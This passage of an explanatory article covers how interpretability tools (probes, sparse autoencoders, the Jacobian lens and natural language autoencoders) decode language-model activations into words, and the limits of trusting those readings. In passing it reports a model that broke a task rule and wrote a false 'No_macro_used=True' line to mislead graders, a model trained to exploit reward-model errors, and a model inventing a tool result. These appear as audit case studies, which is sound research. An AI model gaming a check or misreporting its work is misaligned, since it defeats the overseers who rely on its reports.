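# Reading concepts from a language model's activations and checking them against its behaviour

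## What can be read from a model's activations, and what it means to match behaviour

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many steps of arithmetic, and uses the result to choose the next piece of text. The lists in the middle are the model's activations, and people can't interpret them just by looking at them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have built tools that translate activations into words. Some tools give a short label, such as "elephants", and others write a few sentences. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already reads such descriptions when it audits a new model before release, partly to catch things that the model's own output leaves out. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the words. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what an activation is and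 what a word decoded from one could correctly describe.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them. Interpretability researchers call this list the residual stream, and *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, compares it to a memory that every part of the model can use. The list starts out containing little more than the identity of the token at that position. It then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds an update, and part of each layer brings in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are its prediction of the next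 token.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model of 50 layers therefore gives 50,000 activations, and each could yield a different word. A researcher who reports "elephants" has decoded it from one of them, say at layer 30 on the comma after the fourth word, so the result describes that activation rather than what the model is thinking in general. The model under study is called the target model, to distinguish it from any second model that translates the activations into words.

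### Concepts as directions

Most decoding methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses an activation h as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept that the model represents at that point. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to sliders, with each input moving the model's state by varying amounts along thousands of them.

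An invented model with activations of only two numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the direction for elephants be (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for secrecy (0.8, −0.6). Both arrows have length 1, and they stand at right angles. Now the model processes a sentence about a smuggled elephant, and its activation contains three units of elephants and one unit of secrecy:

3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 1.8)

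Both of the resulting numbers mix the two concepts. The 2.6, for example, is 1.8 from elephants plus 0.8 from secrecy. We can recover the elephant value by multiplying the activation by the elephant direction, entry by entry, and adding the results: 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3. Doing the same with the secrecy direction gives 1. A linear probe does essentially this. It is a simple classifier that detects one property by taking a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, with weights learned from labelled examples.

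In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the activation, runs the remaining layers, and looks at how the output changes. Adding two more units of secrecy to the toy activation gives (4.2, 0.6). A probe would now measure three units of secrecy and still three of elephants, because the arrows are perpendicular.

If a third concept, love, has the direction (1, 0), the original activation has a love reading of 2.6, although no love went into it. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third must overlap with at least one of the others. Thousands of dimensions leave far more room, but *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models often need to represent more concepts than they have neurons. If so, some overlap is unavoidable, and a weak love reading may come from another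 concept.

The classic way to find a concept's direction, described in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), is to take pairs that differ in a single respect and subtract one from the other. For example, "men" minus "women" gives roughly the same vector as "king" minus "queen". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. The result for the "loving" stories was the "loving" vector. Each vector's label comes from the researchers' instruction to the model, so the label is only as accurate as the stories' portrayal of that emotion.

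Another method derives directions from the model's outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to an activation shifts the scores of possible output tokens, now or later in the text, on average over a thousand prompts. This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The lens produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce across contexts, whether or not the model produces them in this one.

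A given concept may not have a direction at all. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, but it doesn't imply that any particular concept has a direction, so evidence of a direction for gender is no evidence of one for secrecy. Results also depend on which concept researchers test for. Probes on a model trained on records of the board game Othello did poorly at telling black discs from white (62–75% accuracy). When researchers tested for "my disc" and "your disc" instead, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. If they had tested only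 for black and white, they could have wrongly concluded that the activations didn't represent the board.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that a steering vector can change it. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

### Three things a decoded word may match

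Say a tool decodes "secrecy" and the word looks right. It could be right about the text the model has processed, about the text the model is going to write, or about an internal state that helps to produce what it writes. Invented cases for each of the three words show how far apart these are:

| Decoded word | Text already processed | Text about to be written | State that produces the text |
|---|---|---|---|
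| "elephants" | The prompt describes a zoo | The answer will name an elephant | The model has inferred "elephant" and computes an unrelated answer from it |
| "secrecy" | The prompt is a spy story | The reply will mention a secret | The model has a plan to conceal something |
| "love" | The prompt is a love poem | The reply will have a warm tone | The model has something like a feeling |

The columns can overlap, and in a chat about elephants the first two nearly always will, but they differ often enough to measure. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) studied directions that sparse autoencoders (networks that break an activation into a few active directions out of a large learned set) had found in Google's Gemma 2 models. One direction was active on the word "primary" in the input. Steering with it at moderate strength had no recognisable effect, and at high strength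 the model kept repeating "school", as though continuing from the word "primary". Another direction had "hair" as its top word, but it did not tend to respond to hair in the input. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Of the thousands of directions sampled, few scored high on both tracking the input and driving the output. Directions that track the input dominated the first half of the layers, and directions that drive the output dominated the last third. The middle layers scored low on both, and Arad and colleagues suggest that directions there may do intermediate work.

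A label based on a direction's input meaning can therefore mislead about its output meaning, and vice versa. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction that responds to "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely" when amplified. For 70.7% of the directions with reliable interpretations of both meanings, the two were not equivalent. Language models did much of the judging, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but human raters agreed well with the automatic scores on a sample of 40.

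*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers told a Claude model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any thought it detected. They began its answer with a claim to have detected one, and the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The Jacobian lens had already shown "elephant" near the top of its list much earlier, at a comma in the prompt. The prompt had nothing to do with elephants, so the word matched text still to come. The researchers guessed that the model drew on that earlier position when it chose its answer. To test this, they added the direction for another word, such as "lightning", across the user's turn. In most trials the model then reported the planted word, and only when the report was due. This makes the guess about "elephant" plausible but doesn't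 quite prove it, because planting a word is different from showing that a word already present had the same effect.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a close case of secrecy as a plan. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models that turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts in code. It used a macro anyway and wrote "No_macro_used=True" at the top of the script. The text decoded from its activations described this line as a trick to mislead whoever would grade the work. The output contains the false line but no statement of its purpose to compare with that description. If the same tool had produced similar text about misleading someone while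 the model was summarising a spy novel, the obvious reading would be that the text reflected the plot.

A reading of "love" is even harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues measured their "loving" vector on eight user messages, including a complaint that the last answer was useless and a report of being fired without warning. In all eight, the reading rose substantially between the end of the user's message and the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, so it wasn't simply echoing the user's mood. Readings of the emotion vectors at that colon also predicted the emotional content of the reply better than readings at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). The natural interpretation is that the readings at the colon reflect the tone of the coming reply. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and don't, by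 themselves, keep a lasting record of anyone's emotional state, including the Assistant's. The researchers state that their results do not imply subjective experience.

### Why agreement with behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient

Comparing a decoded word with what the model writes doesn't show whether the decoding tool works. If the tool gives "elephants", it could be wrong even though the model writes about elephants, or right even though the model writes about tax law.

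A word decoded from a model's activations can be correct even if it appears in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens shows the word "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, such swaps produced the answer that fit the substituted concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Models can also keep a concept active on request while they write about something else. Requiring decoded words to match the output would exclude these readings, which make decoding useful because they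 provide information that the output doesn't.

A word decoded with the same lens can also agree with the model's behaviour without explaining it. Given a passage in Spanish, the model continues in fluent Spanish, and "Spanish" appears in the readout. When the researchers exchanged the Spanish direction for the French one, the model still continued in Spanish. But when they asked it to name a famous author in the passage's language, the exchange changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model must have some other representation of the language that keeps its continuation in Spanish, and the decoded word does not come from that representation.

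A tool's answers can also agree with a model's behaviour because the input text is enough to infer them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods in which one language model answers questions about another's activations, for instance about the currency of a country named in the text. With Llama 3.1 as both models, the better method averaged 64% correct over six kinds of fact. The same model also averaged 64% when given only the original text and the question, without activations. A tool could therefore pass a test like this without revealing anything about the target model beyond its input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the full input would also score well on their own quantitative tests.

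### Four questions for the evidence

The output alone can't settle the matter, so the evidence has to answer four questions separately. One is where the words come from. If "elephants" is decoded while a model processes a page about a zoo, the word might reflect something the model has computed, the text of the page, or the describing model's general knowledge of zoos. Li and colleagues call information "privileged" only if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model. "Elephants" is a poor candidate for privileged information when it is decoded from a page about a zoo, but a much better one when it is decoded at a comma in a prompt about planted thoughts.

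Truth matters most for descriptions, because a description several sentences long makes several claims, and some can be false while the rest are true. Anyone with the prompt can check a claim about it, but there is no such text for checking a claim about the model's plans or suspicions. When Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer in one of Anthropic's safety tests, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the decoded descriptions included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare this with the model's belief, which nobody can observe. They can only test whether such readings rise and fall when they make a scenario look more or less like a test.

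Whether a concept has a causal role is a separate question, and it has to be asked about a particular behaviour. In the Spanish passage, "Spanish" affects which author the model names but has no visible effect on the language in which the model continues.

The last question is what the word means, which remains unanswered even when the other three have good answers. "Secrecy" doesn't specify whose secret it is, who it is kept from, or whether the model is moving towards concealment or away from it. A model that is about to refuse to keep a secret presumably has to represent secrecy too. Similarly, a "loving" reading before a reply may come from the activation, track the concept and change what the model writes, yet reflect only that the model is preparing a kind answer to someone who has just lost their job.

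## How autoencoders turn activations into labels and descriptions

How much to trust a decoded word depends partly on how the tool produced it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input after converting it into a restricted intermediate form, called the code. If the copy is close to the original, the code must have kept much of the information in it. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the code is a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and someone later labels the entries in words. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English text.

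### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder converts an activation h into a code z with one entry for each feature, and the decoder converts z into a reconstruction ĥ. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, write the two steps as follows:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of learned constants. The encoder works like a large bank of linear probes, each taking a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The function f then sets the low results to zero. In Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, f keeps a feature's value only if it reaches a threshold learned for that feature. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by the feature's direction and adds up the results. The code is much longer than the activation, with about 262,000 features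 in most of the SAEs that Meng and colleagues used.

In the invented model with two-number activations, the activation (2.6, 1.8) contains three units of elephants and one of secrecy. Suppose the SAE has features for elephants, secrecy and love, and its encoder weights equal their directions. The weighted sums are then 3, 1 and 2.6, as before. If the threshold is 0.5 for elephants and secrecy and 3 for love, the code is (3, 1, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. If the threshold for love were below 2.6, the code would be (3, 1, 2.6). The decoder would then add 2.6 units of the love direction, (1, 0), and produce (5.2, 1.8), which is far from the original.

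Training has to find directions, encoder weights and thresholds that work for a huge number of activations at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that it minimises, the loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the activation and those of its reconstruction. The second term is the number of non-zero entries in the code, multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. Without this second term, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features, hardly any of which would have a meaning people could recognise.

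The choice of λ affects which concepts appear in the code. At λ = 0.1, the toy code with both elephants and secrecy has a loss of 0 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, while elephants alone leave an error of 1 and a loss of 1.1. At λ = 2, the two losses are 4 and 3, so training would push towards the code without secrecy, although the activation contains some. A concept missing from the code may therefore still be present in the activation. Different concepts can also give the same exact reconstruction. For example, 2.25 units of elephants and 1.25 of love also add up to (2.6, 1.8), with just as many active features. Training can select between such codes only by what works best over many activations.

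Researchers usually take a feature's direction from the decoder, because the encoder's weights needn't point in the direction of the concept. To detect the feature, the encoder may need weights that cancel out overlapping concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen caution that an SAE may not find every feature a model has.

### Labels from the texts that activate a feature most

After training, a feature has a number and a direction but no name. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, describes the usual way to name one. Researchers pick a feature, retrieve the texts on which it is most active, and put the relevant tokens and their values into a short prompt. A language model proposes a label, such as "elephants", and the researchers check it against the same texts. The study treats these labels as brief aids to interpretation, not definitive names for parts of the model. Neuronpedia,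 a public website for interpretability research, offers such labels for the features of many open models.

The procedure always produces a label, even when the texts have little in common. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen features from a very large SAE at one layer of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the most active texts showed no coherent pattern. The Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the full sample. This figure may not hold for other SAEs or layers. Good labels were more common near the start of the SAE's feature list, where training had concentrated the features that matter most for reconstruction. Still, someone who picks a feature from such a list at random shouldn't assume that the label fits.

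A better check uses texts that weren't used to write the label. A second language model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and researchers compare its predictions with the real activations. Suppose a feature labelled "elephants" is active in 20 of 100 new passages. The second model predicts activity in 25 passages and is right about 18 of them. Its precision is 18/25, or 72%, and its recall is 18/20, or 90%. The F1 score, a common way to combine the two, is 2 × 18 / (25 + 20) = 0.80.

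A good score for the label "elephants" only shows that mentions of elephants predict the feature's activity well. If nearly every zoo page in the sample mentions elephants, a feature for zoos would also score well under that label. Testing the label on pages about zoos without elephants would expose the mistake. More text wouldn't help if a feature is active throughout spy stories and makes the model write short, clipped dialogue. The label "secrecy" would predict that feature's activity very well, because spy stories are full of secrets, but secrecy has nothing to do with what the feature does. The scoring model gets no information about how changing the feature affects the output.

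Meng and colleagues cite earlier studies that found these faults in practice, including labels that miss a feature's effect on the output and labels so general that they fit many features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a finding that a neuron's apparent meaning varied with the dataset of texts researchers used to identify it.

### Labels from human tags and from the direction itself

Jørgensen and Hansen's own method replaces the language model's summary with labels people had already written. They used posts from eleven forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If that share exceeded a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. For each feature-tag pair, they tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and kept the one with the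 best F1 score.

An ordinary F1 score depends on how common a tag is, so the researchers recalculated it as if each tag applied to one post in a thousand. False alarms then count heavily, and a high score requires a threshold that picks out posts mainly about the topic. This suits the data because users often don't tag topics they mention only in passing. For example, a post about applying for a PhD may discuss Europe without carrying a "Europe" tag. They also required at least 50 posts per tag, removed features that appeared to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best of the remaining pairs.

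The tags have an advantage over a summary of top texts because the people who wrote them knew nothing about the features. They also cover posts where a feature is inactive, which a list of its most active texts leaves out. But Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that a match with a tag is still a correlation, and they were surprised by how often steering with the chosen features made the model write about the tagged topic. The method can find only what people tag. It could find a feature for elephants if enough posts had that tag, but not one for a writer's plan to conceal something, because nobody tags posts that way. The researchers kept only the best matches, so their results apply to a small selection of features, and most features in the SAE remain unlabelled.

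Meng and colleagues instead trained a language model to label a feature from its direction alone. They added the direction to the activations of Gemma 3 27B at layer 16, over the last few tokens of a fixed prompt for naming the concept, and trained the later layers to output the feature's label. After training on 48,000 pairs, the model's labels for new features agreed with Neuronpedia's in 52%, 56% and 81% of cases on three test sets, up from below 3% before training. When Meng and colleagues added two directions at once, one labelled "love and enthusiasm" and the other "coffee and its contexts", the model output "love of coffee".

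Examples like this make it plausible that the direction itself carries much of the meaning. The agreement figures are weaker evidence, partly because the judge, another language model, accepted labels that were broader, narrower or closely associated. The Neuronpedia labels were also based on the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Meng and colleagues filtered those labels for quality, but a mistake shared by the training and test labels would raise the score.

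### From answering questions to open descriptions

SAE labels describe features one at a time, so a reader has to work out what a combination of active features means. Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about a whole activation. The main early example is LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, which trains a model on activations paired with questions whose answers are already known from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce an example in which the assistant is instructed to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

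*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) places activation oracles in the same line of work. These are models trained with LatentQA to answer arbitrary questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced them, found that the oracles answered better if they first learned to reproduce the text around an activation. All of these methods need training data with known answers, which limits what the models can learn to report. An oracle can also produce a plausible answer from the question alone, for example when someone asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple changes to the wording of a question changed their scores by around 10%.

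A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* page explains that nobody can grade a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes, but a second model can try to rebuild the activation from the description. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023 under the name Consistency Lens, and Chalnev independently built a closely related system at about the same time as Anthropic.

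### The two halves of a natural language autoencoder

The verbalizer is a language model with the same architecture as the target model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and has a placeholder token where the vector should go. A language model normally starts by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation they want to read. The verbalizer then runs as usual, writing its description one token at a time.

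A network doesn't normally receive activations from its middle layers as input, so their scale matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 and then multiply it by a large constant. They suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers with little change and reaches the layers whose weights can use it. The 75th percentile of the lengths of ordinary activations at the same layer works reasonably well as the constant.

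Setting every activation's length to 1 removes information about its overall strength. In the toy model, three units of elephants with one of secrecy gives the same input as thirty with ten. A description could correctly give elephants more weight than secrecy, but it couldn't reflect how strongly the model represented the pair.

The reconstructor is also a language model with the target's architecture, but it stops at the layer the activation came from. The released NLA for Llama 3.3 70B reads layer 53 of 80, and kitft's *NLA Models* lists its verbalizer at 71 billion parameters and its reconstructor at 47 billion. The reconstructor receives the description inside another fixed prompt, which presents it as a text to summarise. The researchers then apply an affine map to the reconstructor's activation at the final token, multiplying it by a learned table of weights and adding a learned list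 of constants. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor needs this map to convert the state of a model that has just read a description inside a prompt into the state of a model partway through some other text.

The same paper contrasts this design with the SAE, whose code consists of entries from a learned dictionary that are labelled later. Swapping all of an SAE's labels would leave its reconstructions unchanged, because the decoder never uses them. The second half of an NLA receives only the text from the first half, so changing the text can change the reconstruction. This ties the text more closely to the activation than a feature label is, but the text can still be false when the reconstruction is good.

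### The warm start

Training an NLA from untouched copies of the target model doesn't work well. The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of an embedding, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, a round of supervised training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

The training data comes from passages of text cut at random points, each paired with the target model's activation at its last token. Claude reads each cut passage, names the four or five most important features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, and describes the very end of the passage. One passage, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, ends mid-word at "Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude notes that the dynasty's name needs completing, the story is moving on to a cabinet meeting, and the style is that of a formal chronicle.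 The verbalizer then learns to produce such a summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

Claude never sees the activation, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. Training on them teaches the verbalizer a format and a way of talking about activations. It can also affect the content, since *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA first trained on implausible statements kept making them. At this stage the reconstructions already reach a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of around 0.3 to 0.4.

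### Training on reconstruction

After the warm start, both halves train together to reduce the average squared error between the original activation and the reconstruction. With V for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − R(d)‖², where d is a description sampled from V(h)

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of activations from text that the target model has processed.
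2. Sample several descriptions of each activation from the verbalizer.
3. Run the reconstructor on every description and measure the squared error.
4. Adjust the reconstructor so that its output for these descriptions moves closer to the original activations.
5. Adjust the verbalizer so that descriptions with a low error become more likely and those with a high error less likely.

The reconstructor learns to predict activations from descriptions by ordinary regression, with calculus giving the small change to each weight that reduces the error. This method can't train the verbalizer, because a description consists of separate words, and a word can't change by a small amount. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a reward equal to minus the reconstructor's squared error.

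For open models, the researchers use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares descriptions of the same activation. Suppose four descriptions give errors of 0.12, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.18. The average is 0.15, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely, and barely changes the probability of the other two. Because the reward applies to the whole description, a false sentence in the first one would become more likely along with the useful ones, unless other samples without it had lower errors.

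*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the training settings for a fairly small NLA that reads layer 24 of the open model Qwen3-8B. Training ran for 500 steps, each using 256 activations with eight descriptions per activation, for a total of 128,000 activations and just over a million descriptions.

Anthropic's version used a slightly different reward. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog article about the method, gives it as minus the logarithm of the squared error. Halving the error therefore raises the reward by the same amount whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. The researchers added the logarithm because a few unusually long activations produced enormous errors. They now set every activation to length 1, so the logarithm is no longer needed for that purpose. In informal tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues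 got better writing at the same FVE without it, though training was slower.

Gibberish would give as low a reconstruction error as readable English if the reconstructor learned to decode it. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. A second term therefore penalises the verbalizer when its next-token probabilities move away from those of the version it started from. It measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Bazzani and Mossing give this term a weight of 0.01.

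The penalty and the warm start keep the descriptions recognisable. At the end of training, they are still short paragraphs with topic headings, like the ones Claude wrote. But the writing gets steadily worse during training, and late descriptions can contain contradictory claims and half-finished quotations.

### What the reconstruction score measures

An error of 0.15 means little without something to compare it with. FVE compares it with the error from always guessing the average activation:

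FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70, meaning the NLA's error is 70% lower. An NLA that did no better than guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The comparison matters because activations have a lot in common. When every activation has length 1, the error of guessing the average equals 1 minus the squared length of the average activation. An error of 0.50 therefore means that the part common to all activations accounts for half of their squared length, and FVE does not count that half. If the activations were more similar and guessing the average gave an error of only 0.30, the same reconstruction error of 0.15 would give an FVE of 0.50.

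Scores from different projects are hard to compare for the same reason. According to the notes to *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, an independent attempt at the method, another common choice of baseline would raise its FVE by about 10 percentage points. Its test used only 20 prompts, and the score could be off by about 5 points either way.

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated ended with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. Others have reached similar values with open models. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps of reinforcement learning. In *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft reports 0.752 on the training data for a smaller Qwen model, so the figure for new text may be lower.

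An FVE of 0.70 is an average over many activations, and a particular description may score much higher or lower. FVE also doesn't measure the proportion of a description's sentences that are true. If "elephants" accounts for most of the difference between an activation and the average activation, a description could score highly because of that one word and be wrong about everything else.

### Layers, length and cost

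A standard NLA reads one layer, and what it finds can depend on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network gave descriptions that mentioned reward models. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's particular habits but not the reward models behind them.

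Bazzani and Mossing found something similar in copies of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", an NLA trained on layer 24 recovered the secret more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. They then built a verbalizer that takes in 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. It recovered these six words more often than the standard version, and did about as well or better on their other tests. Having the reconstructor rebuild several layers did not clearly help.

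Long transcripts are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position of a 1,000-token prompt at a single layer takes about 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Audits of longer transcripts must therefore sample positions, and may miss a thought that the model represented only briefly. An SAE needs only a couple of matrix multiplications per activation, so it is far easier to run over a whole conversation.

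Shorter descriptions would help. According to *NLA explanations can be shortened*, adding a small length penalty when training NLAs for Qwen3-8B made descriptions about 40% shorter and reduced FVE by only 0.015. An even smaller penalty removed 28% of the tokens with almost no effect on FVE. Evidently much of a standard description contributes little to reconstruction, though some of that text may still be useful to a reader.

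Another way to save computation is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. Whether this works depends on how long the information lasts. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made the secret words harder to recover, because they showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to look something up with a broken tool and invented the result. Signs that the model represented the result as invented appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging made them easier to detect until the averaging window grew longer than the passage.

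Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning that raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours. This excludes the earlier warm start. Most readers will use an NLA that someone else has trained. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers two on a public web page, one for Gemma at layer 41 and one for Llama at layer 53.

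Each NLA is also trained for one target model, but auditors often receive a modified copy. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) observes that training a new verbalizer for every copy would take more resources than the audit. Retraining may not be necessary when the changes are small. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that existing NLAs worked on lightly modified versions of their target models without further training, and that reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. Anthropic's researchers also saw good transfer between versions of Claude but didn't study it carefully.

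A trained verbalizer can also label an SAE's features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a blog post for Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) passed SAE directions to Gemma's verbalizer as though they were activations. Some of the resulting descriptions matched the texts on which the features were most active, and generating them cost less than asking a frontier model for labels. When they used the reconstructor to turn existing labels into directions, the match was almost always poor. Lin and Chanin call the experiment "super unscientific" and have no explanation for why it sometimes works. One difficulty is that the verbalizer was trained on whole activations, which mix many concepts, while a single feature's direction is a different kind of input.

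## The case for using decoded descriptions as evidence

An NLA takes far more compute to run than an SAE or a probe, so it needs to provide something they don't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it provides hypotheses. At the start of an audit, researchers often have only a vague idea of why a model behaved as it did, but they must choose a property before using a probe, or a question before using an activation oracle. An NLA requires neither, so its descriptions can include something that nobody had thought to ask about, which researchers can then test by other means. Descriptions used this way can be worth having even if some details are wrong, provided that they lead to useful findings often enough.

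### Why start from a description?

The lack of a question also makes a description stronger evidence. An activation oracle can guess what the researcher suspects from the wording of a question and answer accordingly. The verbalizer gets the same fixed prompt for every activation, so "Russian" in a description must come from somewhere else, though possibly only from the text the model has processed.

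Researchers could also ask the target model directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with doing this to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. A model answering a later question can use the whole transcript to reach conclusions it hadn't reached at the time, whereas the verbalizer has only one activation to work from. The model might also lie, whereas the verbalizer is rewarded according to how much of the activation its text captures, so it may report something the model would have hidden. The researchers call the verbalizer's first advantage speculative and claim only that the second may hold.

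An NLA has a much larger vocabulary than an SAE. An SAE might show active features for Russia, translation and informal English, while an NLA's description can include how they relate, such as that the user seems to be a Russian speaker whose message someone translated. An NLA might also pick up information that a model doesn't represent as directions, which SAEs and linear probes may miss. Because the output is ordinary text, AI agents can search and summarise thousands of descriptions at once.

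The training reward measures only reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that descriptions become more useful to people as training goes on. To check, the researchers built five tests in which they knew what an activation ought to contain, such as a user's occupation when the context implies it. Scores rose during training for NLAs on three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On the classification test, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also generally agreed with the SAE features active on the same text, but the researchers found this hard to measure because descriptions tend to be more specific than features.

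Bazzani and Mossing (Mossing also worked on the original NLAs) later wrote tests closer to real audits, including one that checks whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint influenced a model's answer. Every score improved early in training, but some fell as training continued. A higher FVE therefore doesn't always make an NLA better for an audit.

### The authors' reading rules

Decoded descriptions need careful reading because they can contain errors alongside useful information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and decoded the activation at the line break. All five paragraphs of the description mention a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit". But the description also misquotes the carrot line and quotes two things that aren't in the prompt, a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a sentence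 about wearing a white jacket.

The researchers have three rules for reading such text:

- Trust the themes of a description more than its details. In this example, "a rhyme about a rabbit" is a theme and the white jacket is a detail.
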